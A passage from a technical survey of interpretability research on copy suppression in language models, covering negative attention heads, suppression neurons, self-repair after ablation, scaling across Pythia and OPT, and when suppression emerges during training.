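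The same test can pick out suppressing heads in another model. McDougall and colleagues ran it on every head in GPT-2 Medium, and the two that stood out most were among the three that most strongly suppressed the correct name in the names task.

Neither matrix counts how often a word has appeared, but attention could still make suppression grow with repetition. In the toy example, one " love" receives 0.6 of the head's attention, 1.5 times as much as everything else combined. If a second " love" had the same attention score and nothing else changed, the two together would receive three times as much as everything else, or 0.75 of the attention. The head would then subtract 2.25 instead of 1.8. A third would raise the subtraction to about 2.45, and no number of repeats could raise it past 3. Suppression that grows with each repeat and levels off would therefore be weak evidence that a head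 keeps any record of past exposure.

### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

The two matrices show what L10H7 can do in a simplified setting, but not how much of its behaviour on real text is copy suppression, since the head could also do other things. To estimate that share, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head's output except copy suppression and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They call the method copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA).

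The method relies on the fact that a head's output at any position is a sum of vectors, one from each position it attends to. In the notation used earlier, the contribution from position j to position i is

rⱼ = Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

The ablation filters these contributions in two ways:

1. The QK filter ranks the tokens in the text by how strongly the model is predicting them at position i, according to the logit lens. It leaves the contributions from the top 5% alone and replaces all the others with their averages. In a passage of 200 tokens, about ten contributions survive.
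2. The OV filter projects each surviving contribution onto the unembedding direction of the token it came from, and keeps the result only if it is negative. If uⱼ is a vector of length one in that direction, rⱼ becomes min(0, rⱼ · uⱼ) uⱼ.

For "All's fair in love and", the contribution from " love" passes the first filter because the model is predicting " love". The second filter then keeps only the part of that contribution that lowers the logit of " love". Any other effect the head had at " love", such as directly raising the logit of " war", would largely disappear.

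They measured the change in the model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If π is the intact model's distribution over next tokens and π′ is the distribution after an ablation, then

D(π‖π′) = Σᵢ πᵢ log(πᵢ / π′ᵢ)

They averaged this over OpenWebText for CSPA, and again for a mean ablation that removed the head's whole direct effect. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

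1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

where D_CSPA and D_MA are the two averages. If removing the head's effect shifted predictions by 0.010 on average and CSPA shifted them by 0.0023, the score would be 77%. A score of 100% would mean that the filtered head worked exactly like the original, and 0% that it was no better than an averaged output.

L10H7 scored 76.9% with both filters, 95.2% with the QK filter alone and 81.1% with the OV filter alone. Ignoring almost every token that the model isn't predicting therefore lowers the score only slightly, and most of the shortfall comes from reducing the output to a single direction for each attended token. Part of that loss is probably suppression of related forms, because the filter keeps the suppression of " prison" only to the extent that it lies along the direction for " prisons".

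CSPA preserved more of the head's effect on predictions that the head influenced more. McDougall and colleagues divided the predictions into 100 groups by how much ablating the head changed them, and CSPA preserved 88.1% of the effect in the group that changed most.

### What the 76.9% leaves out

The figure depends heavily on how one measures the head's effect. When McDougall and colleagues also calculated it using the loss, copy suppression explained 82% of the head's effect if they compared the average change in loss under the two ablations, but only 45% if they compared the average absolute change. The absolute change is the stricter test because it counts every error. With the plain average, errors in opposite directions cancel, so an account that is wrong about individual predictions can still get the total right.

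KL divergence also gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If a head raises the probability of the correct token from 0.1% to 0.2%, the loss on that prediction falls by 0.69, a large amount, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is less than 0.0004. CSPA discards many such effects because it keeps only suppression of tokens the model already predicts strongly. The main figure therefore looks better than it would under a measure that gave these cases more weight. In the 1% of predictions where the change in loss was most extreme, CSPA still recovered 73.3% of the absolute change, so most of what it misses lies among the head's smaller effects.

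Another problem is that many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50% on the same test. Most of them aren't negative heads, so a good measure of copy suppression should give them low scores. L10H7's 76.9% was the highest score, but the gap between it and other heads is smaller than that figure suggests. The evidence from the QK and OV matrices doesn't have this weakness, since the name movers and duplicate token heads look quite different from L10H7 there.

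The query is also only partly understood. CSPA uses the model's predictions to decide which contributions to keep, but it leaves the head's attention weights unchanged. In a stricter version, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding direction. If the head attends to " love" only because the model is predicting " love", this should change little. But the stricter version preserved just 25% of the head's effect, even though they left the OV circuit unchanged.

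The worst failures often involved proper nouns. McDougall and colleagues therefore let the query also use the directions of related word forms, and fitted a scale and an offset to each vocabulary token's attention score. These changes raised the figure to 61%. Of 6,000 predictions, 57 still differed substantially from the intact model's, and in 39 of these the head attended most to a capitalised word.

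Some other information in the residual stream must help determine where L10H7 attends, but McDougall and colleagues don't know what it represents. In the names task, it contributed slightly more than the unembedding direction to the head's bias toward attending to the right name. It seems to work together with the prediction, because the two tended to matter on the same prompts. This makes it less likely that the head has a second, unrelated function.

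The analysis also simplifies the key. On predictions where L10H7 was most useful, its average attention to the important tokens was 0.21. Reducing their keys to the effective embedding lowered that attention by a median of 0.09, so the surrounding text also affects how strongly the head attends to a token. When the earlier layers could process each token using only that token and the marker that begins the text, the median drop shrank to 0.06.

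L10H7 makes nearly as many predictions worse as it makes better. It still lowers the average loss and reduces the model's overconfidence, but a large part of its benefit comes from a small share of predictions. Most heads in the last three layers also had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions, and two of them, L8H10 and L9H5, did harm more often than not while still helping on average. Even a well-placed correction will often be wrong, because predictions are made before the next word is known.

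Taken together, these results make a strong case that L10H7's largest effects are copy suppression. The case is weaker for its many small effects.

### Suppression in the weights of other heads

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended this kind of analysis to every head in six models, from GPT-2 XL to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They listed token pairs for 20 relations, such as a country and its capital, a word and its opposite, or a name and itself. For each head, they used the OV circuit to find the tokens it would promote most when attending to the first member of a pair, and counted how often the second member was among them. They reversed the signs to score suppression of the second member.

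A head counted as implementing a relation if at least 15% of the pairs passed. Depending on the model, 20% to 36% of the heads that implemented any of the 20 relations had at least one suppressing relation. Suppression is therefore fairly common in the weights of larger models. The method also recovered the two negative name movers in GPT-2 Small without running the model on any names.

These percentages cover much more than copy suppression. They would include a head that suppresses "Paris" when it attends to "France", or one that suppresses the opposite of the word it attends to. Elhelo and Geva also left out the QK circuit, so their scores measure what a head would suppress if it attended to a token, but not what would make it attend there. A head could have the right OV circuit for copy suppression and still attend to tokens regardless of what the model is predicting.

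### Neurons that suppress the token they detect

Like attention heads, the neurons in a multilayer perceptron can lower particular logits. Each neuron measures how strongly the residual stream points in some direction, then adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that measurement.

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They looked in the first half of each network for neurons that respond to at most five tokens. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens was the current input, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, most of which responded to several forms of one word, such as "title" and "titles".

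They then projected each neuron's output vector onto the vocabulary. More than 80% of token detectors suppressed the tokens that activated them. A neuron that responds to "school" promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", which might come next, and suppresses "school" and "schools". One that responds to "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather".

Voita and colleagues interpret this as a way of clearing out information that the model no longer needs. The residual stream starts as a representation of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one, and these neurons remove the current token's representation while helping to build the prediction. Copy suppression instead responds to a token that the model is predicting, which may have appeared hundreds of positions earlier. A token detector acts on the current token whether or not the model is about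 to repeat it. It also responds the same way to a word's first appearance as to its tenth, so it isn't sensitive to repetition in any useful sense, though it might help prevent the same word from appearing twice in a row.

### Neurons that suppress a fixed set of tokens

Some other neurons, late in the network, serve a purpose closer to that of copy suppression. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They projected the neurons' output vectors onto the vocabulary and found some that lower the logits of a small group of related tokens and barely affect the rest. One lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and another lowers those of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years.

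Neurons that promote a group of tokens become more common after the middle of the network. Suppression neurons, which make a group of tokens less likely, increase sharply in the last layers. The pattern was nearly the same in all five versions of GPT-2 Medium and largely the same in five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

Oddly, suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. For example, a neuron that makes years less likely tends to respond just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it responds when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many promoting and suppressing neurons together produce a better estimate than any one could. L10H7 behaves similarly in the names task, where it lowers the right answer's score because the model is already predicting that answer.

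The year neuron and L10H7 select the tokens they suppress in different ways. The neuron's output vector always points against the same group of tokens, so it suppresses years even in a text that has never mentioned one. L10H7 can suppress almost any token in the vocabulary, but only when it can attend to an earlier instance of that token. Either kind of component could correct overconfidence, but L10H7's corrections are tied to copying because they depend on the earlier text.

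Newer models use a more complicated type of neuron, which reads two directions and multiplies the results. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined these neurons in 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. For every neuron, they measured the cosine similarity between each direction it reads and the direction it writes. If the similarity is strongly negative for the main input direction, they call the neuron a depletion neuron. It tends to remove from the stream what it detects there.

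In all 12 models, the median similarity was positive in the early and middle layers and fell below zero by the end. The clearest depletion neurons were mostly in the last few layers. This pattern is reversed in OPT, where Voita and colleagues found neurons suppressing the current token in the first half of the model, and in GPT-2, where neurons with opposed input and output weights are mostly in early layers. Gerstner and Schütze think the type of neuron may explain the difference. The comparison with OPT is also inexact, because Gerstner and Schütze used weights alone, whereas Voita and colleagues identified token detectors by when they were active.

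A late depletion neuron could weaken a predicted word, as in the first and last steps of copy suppression, but it would do so whether or not the word had appeared in the text. Its behaviour can also be harder to interpret than its weights suggest. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, has output weights that point against "again". It often suppresses "again" where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead", but weakly promotes it after "once", where "again" is plausible. Gerstner and Schütze haven't yet ablated these neurons to see what the model loses without them.

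### L1H5, a head that avoids identical tokens

L1H5, an early head in GPT-2 Small, attends to words in the same category as the current token, but its QK circuit suppresses attention to identical tokens. For example, "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "red" attends to "green" and "blue", but "cat" doesn't attend to itself or to an earlier "cat", even though an identical word is the closest possible match. If the text contains nothing else in the same category, the head attends to the marker at the start of the text.

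The pattern depends on the token embeddings and the first perceptron, not on word order. Ablating the model's positional information hardly changes it, and neither does ablating the attention heads in the preceding layer. The head must therefore distinguish "the same word" from "the same kind of word" using the tokens' vectors alone.

Its weights make this possible by rewarding some similarities and penalising others. Most of the behaviour comes from the symmetric part of the head's QK matrix, which gives the same score whichever token is the query. Such a matrix has a set of perpendicular directions pₖ, called eigenvectors, each with a number λₖ, its eigenvalue. The attention score between tokens x and y is

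Σₖ λₖ (pₖ · x)(pₖ · y)

If two tokens point the same way along an eigenvector, the score goes up when its eigenvalue is positive and down when it is negative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one direction represents being an animal and has an eigenvalue of +1, while two others identify cats and dogs respectively and each have an eigenvalue of −1. Let "cat" be (2, 1, 0) and "dog" be (2, 0, 1). The score between "cat" and "dog" is 2 × 2 = 4, because they share only the animal direction. The score between "cat" and another "cat" is 4 − 1 = 3, because they also share the cat direction. A colour word with none of these components would score 0 with either. The head would therefore give a higher score to a different animal than to the same one, and the lowest score to a colour.

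In L1H5, 33 of the 64 eigenvalues are negative, and these lower the scores between identical tokens. Setting them to zero, or making them positive, raises those scores while keeping related words grouped together. Making them 10% more negative lowers the scores further. The number of negative eigenvalues alone proves little, since a matrix of this kind often has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

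L1H5's "self-suppression", as people call it, reduces attention to identical tokens, and the QK result doesn't imply that the head lowers any token's logit. Its query comes from the current token, and the pattern appears in the second layer, long before the model has formed a prediction. L10H7's attention pattern is almost the opposite, because it has to attend to an identical token in order to suppress it. A head that avoids exact matches, as L1H5 does, could not carry out the second step of copy suppression.

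## Removing heads, and how the results change with model size

Copy suppression makes ablation a misleading test of how much a component matters. Removing a copying head also removes much of the suppression it would have triggered, so the model loses less than the head was contributing.

Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later component that depends on it subtracts 0.7x, for a net gain of 0.3x. Removing the early component ends both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses this example to explain one form of self-repair. The term covers any case where later components change their output in ways that offset damage to an earlier one. "Repair" is slightly misleading here, because the later component only stops subtracting and does not take over the lost work.

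### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues first observed self-repair in the names task. When they ablated the name movers in GPT-2 Small, other heads began to copy the right name in their place. They called these heads backup name movers and suspected that they arose from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by switching off parts of a network at random.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that self-repair doesn't require dropout. They gave 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", to a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top prediction with how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. For most layers and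 prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although it should be at least as large because damage can spread to later layers.

Two changes in later layers explained the difference. Removing one attention layer made a later one contribute more than before, which McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect. Late multilayer perceptrons also lowered the logit of the top prediction by less than they had before. For layers in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The perceptrons' share of the repair grew with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of it.

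It is odd that a model can compensate for removed layers, since nobody removes them in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculated that training might occasionally break a component, so a network that could compensate would do better. The perceptrons' behaviour doesn't need this explanation. If they already oppose the top prediction in the intact model, they will oppose it less when the prediction weakens, even if no component ever broke during training.

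### Negative heads and backup heads

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair in the names task comes from copy suppression. They ablated the name movers in GPT-2 Small and recorded each later component's direct contribution to the gap between the two names' logits, before (x) and after (y). The share of self-repair due to component c is then

(y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum covers every component after the name movers. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39%.

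The two heads changed because they had lost their input from the name movers. When McDougall and colleagues replaced only that input with values from a prompt about unrelated names, the heads' extra attention to "Mary" over "John" fell to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. This is a problem for any simple comparison with habituation, because most of the response disappeared even though the sentence, and so the exposure to "Mary", stayed the same.

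Much of the remaining repair came from backup heads, which contribute little in the intact model and start to help once the name movers are gone. They reach a similar result by a different route:

| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| When the name movers predict a name | Attend to it more | Attend to it less |
| Effect of attending to a name | Lower its logit | Raise its logit |
| Without the name movers | Lower the right name's logit less | Raise the right name's logit more |

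The difference is visible in the weights. McDougall and colleagues combined each name mover's OV circuit with the QK circuits of later heads, and ranked 141 names by how strongly each later head would attend to them after the name mover had copied one. For all three name movers, the copied name had a median rank of 1 for L11H10 and 141, the lowest possible, for the backup head L11H2.

The unembedding direction explains only part of the negative heads' response, just as it explains only part of L10H7's attention on ordinary text. It has little effect on most backup heads.

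Suppressing heads also compensate for each other. When L10H7 lowers a word's logit, L11H10 in the next layer has a weaker prediction to act on and suppresses it less. Removing L10H7 therefore makes L11H10 suppress more. L11H10 accounts for up to half of L10H7's small indirect effect on the loss. Ablation can thus understate the importance of suppressing heads as well as copying heads.

### Repair on ordinary text

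The names task and the factual prompts are both narrow, so Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text. They removed one attention head at a time from models ranging from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B, using up to a million tokens of the Pile, the dataset on which EleutherAI trained Pythia. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

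If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where they contributed most. But the repair was usually incomplete, and it varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads, the size of the direct effect barely predicted how much the logit would change.

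Some of the repair came from a step that has nothing to do with copying. Before the unembedding, the network divides the residual stream by a scaling factor, which grows with the length of the vector. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the removal, and nothing else changes, then

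change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head was adding 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this as a rough figure.

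Individual neurons also contributed to self-repair by opposing the removed head less than before. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied, though which neuron did this varied by prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

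### Repair as opposition that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to react to damage were responding to the damaged component all along, and that ablation reveals this only because it changes their input so abruptly. They tested the idea by varying a signal gradually instead of deleting it.

Ahmad and colleagues asked versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral whether short factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a series of values, labeled by a number λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their natural values, at λ = −1 they have the values they would take on the opposite version of the statement, and at λ = 0 they are halfway between. The researchers then measured how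 much each of 81 later units, mostly neurons, contributed to the right verdict.

A unit that switched on only in an emergency would contribute a constant amount until the signal became weak, and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 units were close to a straight line:

contribution = b + γλ

Here b is the unit's baseline and γ its slope. For 52 units the slope was negative, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of a unit's full range. Ahmad and colleagues picked the units because their weights pointed towards or against words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be lower in the network as a whole.

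They ran the same test on Wang's heads in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. This suggests that negative and backup heads differ less than it seemed. In the intact model λ is 1, so a head contributes b + γ. A head with b = 0 and a slope γ of −0.4 subtracts 0.4 from the gap in the intact model and nothing when the signal reaches zero, like a negative head. A head with the same slope but b = 0.4 contributes nothing in the intact model and adds 0.4 when the signal reaches zero, like a backup head.

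The straight line describes how much a head's contribution changes, but not how the head produces the change. Heads with the same slope can have opposite attention patterns and OV circuits, as McDougall's weight analysis found. The neurons in the true-or-false task also aren't known to be copy suppressors, since the experiment doesn't show that their effect depends on a word having appeared earlier.

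### An exact account of the damage

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) examines why compression harms some models more than others. Compression reduces the memory or computation a model needs by storing its weights less precisely or deleting some of its components. To compare models of different sizes, the researchers divided the effect of removing heads into parts that add up exactly to the total. They used the names task and removed what they call retrieval heads. This group is broader than the name movers, the heads that attend to the right name and raise its logit.

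Let m be the right name's logit minus the repeated name's logit. Each component i makes a direct contribution aᵢ to m, measured with the intact model's scaling factor. These contributions account for all of m except a remainder n, so

m = Σᵢ aᵢ + n

Gupta and colleagues sorted the components into the removed heads, the copy-suppression heads and everything else, and defined five quantities:

- The deficit D is the total contribution lost from the removed heads.
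- The release R is the change in the copy-suppression heads' total contribution. It is positive when they subtract less than before.
- The backup response B is the change in the total contribution of all the other heads and perceptrons.
- The normalisation term N is the change in n, which comes almost entirely from the change in the scaling factor.
- The harm H is the fall in m, the loss that reaches the model's output.

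The change in m is the sum of the changes in its parts:

−H = −D + R + B + N

Reversing the signs gives

H = D − R − B − N

This is an accounting identity and would hold for any model. It is useful because Gupta and colleagues could measure every term and so show how much of the repair comes from copy suppression switching off.

Standing suppression, or S, is their term for the total that copy-suppression heads subtract in an undamaged model. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, it was 0.41 logits, about 9% of the gap between the two names. When they removed the ten strongest retrieval heads, the suppressing heads subtracted only 0.09, so R was 0.41 − 0.09 = 0.32. The backup response added 0.51 and normalisation about 0.14, for a total repair of 0.97 logits, meaning that the gap shrank by 0.97 less than the ten heads had been contributing. Copy suppression supplied about a third of the repair,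 not far from McDougall's 39% in GPT-2 Small.

Release can't exceed the amount the suppressing heads were originally subtracting. When Gupta and colleagues removed twenty or more heads from GPT-2 XL, the backup response was at least twice as large as the release.

Another experiment, on Pythia models, separated the two responses more directly. Gupta and colleagues hid the retrieval heads' output from selected later heads but left it in place for the rest of the network, rather than removing the retrieval heads entirely. The copy-suppression heads subtracted less, as they had after a full removal, but the backup heads hardly changed or contributed slightly less. Suppression therefore seems to depend directly on the copied signal, while the backup heads seem to react to wider changes in the network. This supports treating negative and backup heads as separate types, even if both respond linearly.

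### Smaller models suppress more

Gupta and colleagues repeated the analysis on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia suits this comparison because EleutherAI trained every size on the same data in the same order. Ten heads contribute more in some models than in others, so the researchers compared the models at an equal deficit of 0.5 logits.

Pythia-410M recovered completely, and its repair of about 0.55 logits left the gap slightly wider than before the damage. In Pythia-12B, about 0.38 of the 0.5-logit deficit reached the output. Release alone offset roughly 73% of the deficit in Pythia-410M and little more than 10% in Pythia-12B.

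Standing suppression differed by a similar factor. It was about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M, or 25% of the gap between the names, and about 0.2 logits in Pythia-12B, or 5%. The gap was almost the same in both models (4.31 and 4.32 logits), so the lower percentage reflects weaker suppression. Even if the suppressing heads in Pythia-12B had stopped subtracting, this would have restored only about 0.2 logits.

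However, the results for the models in between don't change smoothly with size. In a separate test, Gupta and colleagues fixed the damage in advance at around 0.8 logits and measured its effects on 2,000 new prompts. The figures below are in logits, and a negative harm means the gap widened.

| Model | Deficit D | Release R | Backup B | Normalisation N | Harm H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
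| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage and the three larger ones repaired less than half, so repair clearly declines with size. Release was large only in Pythia-410M, the smallest model, and almost absent in the next two, which recovered through their backup response instead. Much of the apparent trend in copy suppression therefore depends on Pythia-410M.

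Results from the OPT family gave partial support. Gupta and colleagues tested four OPT models, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, again at a deficit of 0.5 logits. The share of the deficit that remained after release rose with each increase in model size. In the largest model, the remaining deficit slightly exceeded the original, which means that the suppressing heads subtracted a little more after the damage than before.

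Compressing the retrieval heads by rounding their weights to 4-bit integers produced a similar pattern to removing them. In Pythia, the share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between. In OPT, it rose from 41% to 98%. A developer who tested this compression only on a small model could therefore seriously underestimate the harm to a large one.

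### The overshoot hypothesis

To explain why smaller models might suppress more, Gupta and colleagues used the logit lens to measure the gap between the two names after every layer. In the four smaller Pythia models, the average gap rose above its final value and then fell back, which they call an overshoot. In Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, the average gap was largest at the output. They hypothesise that smaller models copy the answer too strongly and later suppress the excess, while larger models form the answer more precisely and have less to correct.

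If this is right, overshoot and suppression should develop together during training. Gupta and colleagues checked this at ten points in the training of each of four Pythia models, and standing suppression broadly followed the size of the overshoot. In some periods both grew, in others both levelled off or declined, and in some cases both stayed weak. But they didn't change either quantity, so something else in training could have driven both. They left out the 2.8B and 12B models because they couldn't confirm where their intermediate versions came from.

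The overshoot also depends on how it is measured, which is a more serious problem. When Gupta and colleagues compared the right name with the average of all other tokens, instead of with the repeated name, the average score peaked at the output in all six models. Part of the late fall in the original measure also comes from the logit lens rescaling the stream at each layer, so they couldn't attribute the fall to copy suppression alone. In the table above, Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B both overshot but released almost no suppression when damaged. Their suppressing heads may have had little to release, or may not have responded to the damage, and neither explanation fits the hypothesis well.

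Copy suppression can also arise without a later head correcting an earlier one. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small networks, trained to sort lists, in which one head copied tokens and another suppressed the same tokens. The two heads worked in parallel, so the suppressing head had no access to the copying head's output, though it still slightly adjusted the result. Toy networks are weak evidence about language models, but these show that suppression can be useful even when the suppressing head cannot detect an overshoot.

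### Does suppression shrink or spread out?

McDougall and colleagues had found a similar decline in Llama-2. They selected positions in OpenWebText where the model's top prediction was a word already in the text, and measured how far each head lowered that word's logit. Both the 7-billion-parameter model and the 13-billion-parameter model had copy-suppression heads, the clearest being L26H28 in the smaller model and L30H24 in the larger. But these heads had a much smaller effect than those in GPT-2 and the other smaller models.

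Some of the Llama-2 heads suppressed copying in ordinary text but not in repeated strings of random tokens. On the names task the effects were even smaller, and the heads no longer split into those that raised the right name's score and those that lowered it. McDougall and colleagues concluded that Llama-2 probably performs the task differently. A weak result on the names task may therefore be a poor measure of how much a large model suppresses copying elsewhere.

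They suggested that models with more attention heads spread each behaviour over more of them. Each head would then do less, but the total could stay the same. The overshoot hypothesis implies that the total falls. Gupta's measure of standing suppression can't distinguish between these possibilities by itself, because it covers only two heads in each Pythia model. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) gives layer and head counts that work out to 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B and 1,024 in Pythia-6.9B. If the larger model spread its suppression over many weak heads, the measure would miss most of it.

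The full accounting is a better test. Any suppressing head outside the chosen pair belongs to the "everything else" group, so if it subtracted less after the damage, the change would appear in B. Spreading suppression over more heads would therefore move repair from R to B without reducing the total. But the total of R and B fell from 0.74 logits in Pythia-410M to 0.22 in Pythia-12B, although the deficit was similar. This suggests that larger models have less suppression to release, at least on the names task.

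B is a net figure, though, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out, and there is some sign of this in Pythia-12B. The attention heads in its "everything else" group added a net 0.07 logits, but when Gupta and colleagues prevented 34 of the most helpful ones from changing, the harm rose by about 0.30. The equivalent set contained nine heads in Pythia-410M and one in Pythia-1B. Responses to damage seem to involve more heads in larger models, but most of these may be backup heads, and nobody has counted how many of them suppress.

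*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) gives another reason to take the idea of spreading seriously. Across 18 models, the contributions opposing a prediction were typically about seven times as large as the net total in its favour. For example, if the net total is 10 logits, components in favour of the prediction add about 80 and components against it subtract about 70. This opposition is thinly spread. Most of it may not be copy suppression, since the figure includes every component whose output happens to point away from the predicted token. Still, a study of the two strongest heads could miss a lot of weak suppression.

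There is fairly good evidence from several model families that individual suppressing heads are weaker in larger models. The evidence that total suppression falls is more limited, because it comes mainly from one task. Measuring how much all heads together lower the logits of words already in the text, in models of several sizes, would help settle whether it does. *Copying Before Suppression* extends its analysis to more Pythia sizes and to GPT-2 and OLMo, but it uses different interventions in different settings, so it doesn't compare the strength of suppression between them.

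### Evidence from newer models

Most of this work concerns models from 2024 or earlier. The closest result from a newer model is in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), which examines Google's Gemma 3 (2025). When a question contains a negation, the model has to lower the probability of the answer it would otherwise give. In the 12-billion-parameter version, head L31H13 contributes to this by drawing on the answer's tokens in the prompt. Setting that contribution to the value it has when the question contains no negation made the original answer about 14% more likely.

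Restoring the full outputs of five selected heads, including L31H13, reversed 21.4% of the shift between the original answer and the alternative, compared with 2.1% for random heads from the same layers. In the 4-billion-parameter version, a different set of five heads reversed 29.5%, compared with 12.0% for random heads. Like copy suppressors, these heads help lower an answer the model would otherwise have given. But L31H13 might promote the answer less when the question contains a negation, without suppressing it. The experiment also didn't test whether the head responds to the model's own prediction, as copy suppression requires.

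*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader kind of opposition. In Llama 3, Gemma, Qwen2, OLMo and Mistral, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and when the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed to match. The effect was absent from Microsoft's Phi models and from GPT-2, which contains the strongest known copy-suppression head. It was also most pronounced in the first two-thirds of the network, whereas copy suppression usually occurs in the late layers. Newer models may therefore correct themselves more continuously, which could leave less for a specialised head to do at the end, but no one has tested this.

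In *HeadVis*, Anthropic researchers Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for exploring what an attention head does across ordinary text, with case studies of four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. None of the four is a copy suppressor. One shows what they call "same-set suppression". Given a country and a list of five cities, it attends to the city that is not in that country. It attended most to the foreign city in 98% of 185 test sentences. Like L1H5's self-suppression in GPT-2 Small, this concerns where the head attends, not how it changes any word's logit.

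Luger and colleagues also suspect that some behaviours are spread across several heads, but they have no confirmed example in a real language model. None of these studies tests for copy suppression in a model released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether current models still have heads dedicated to it.

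## Training checkpoints: when suppression appears and why it might form

Most experiments on suppressing heads use fully trained models, which can't show when a head began to suppress or why it learned to. Checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training, give some evidence on both. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model, the last at step 143,000, and each step covers about 2.1 million tokens. Researchers can run the same prompts through the whole series to see when a behaviour appears.

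Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, did this for the names task in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They scored each head in a model's circuit on how closely it behaved like a name mover or a copy suppressor. Both kinds of head appeared after roughly two to eight billion tokens, at about the time the models learned the task. Copy suppression developed at different speeds and reached different strengths across models.

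Individual heads did not always keep the same role. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's performance stayed stable because other heads took over that role.

### A period when the wrong name wins

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin found that Pythia models get worse at the names task before they get better. In the sentence about Mary and John, early checkpoints tend to rank "John", the repeated name, above "Mary". At step 2,000, Pythia-160M ranked the right name higher on only 31.7% of prompts, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Dahiya and Blondin call a model's lowest score its floor, which was 29.3% for Pythia-410M, also at step 2,000, and 36.3% for Pythia-1B at step 1,000.

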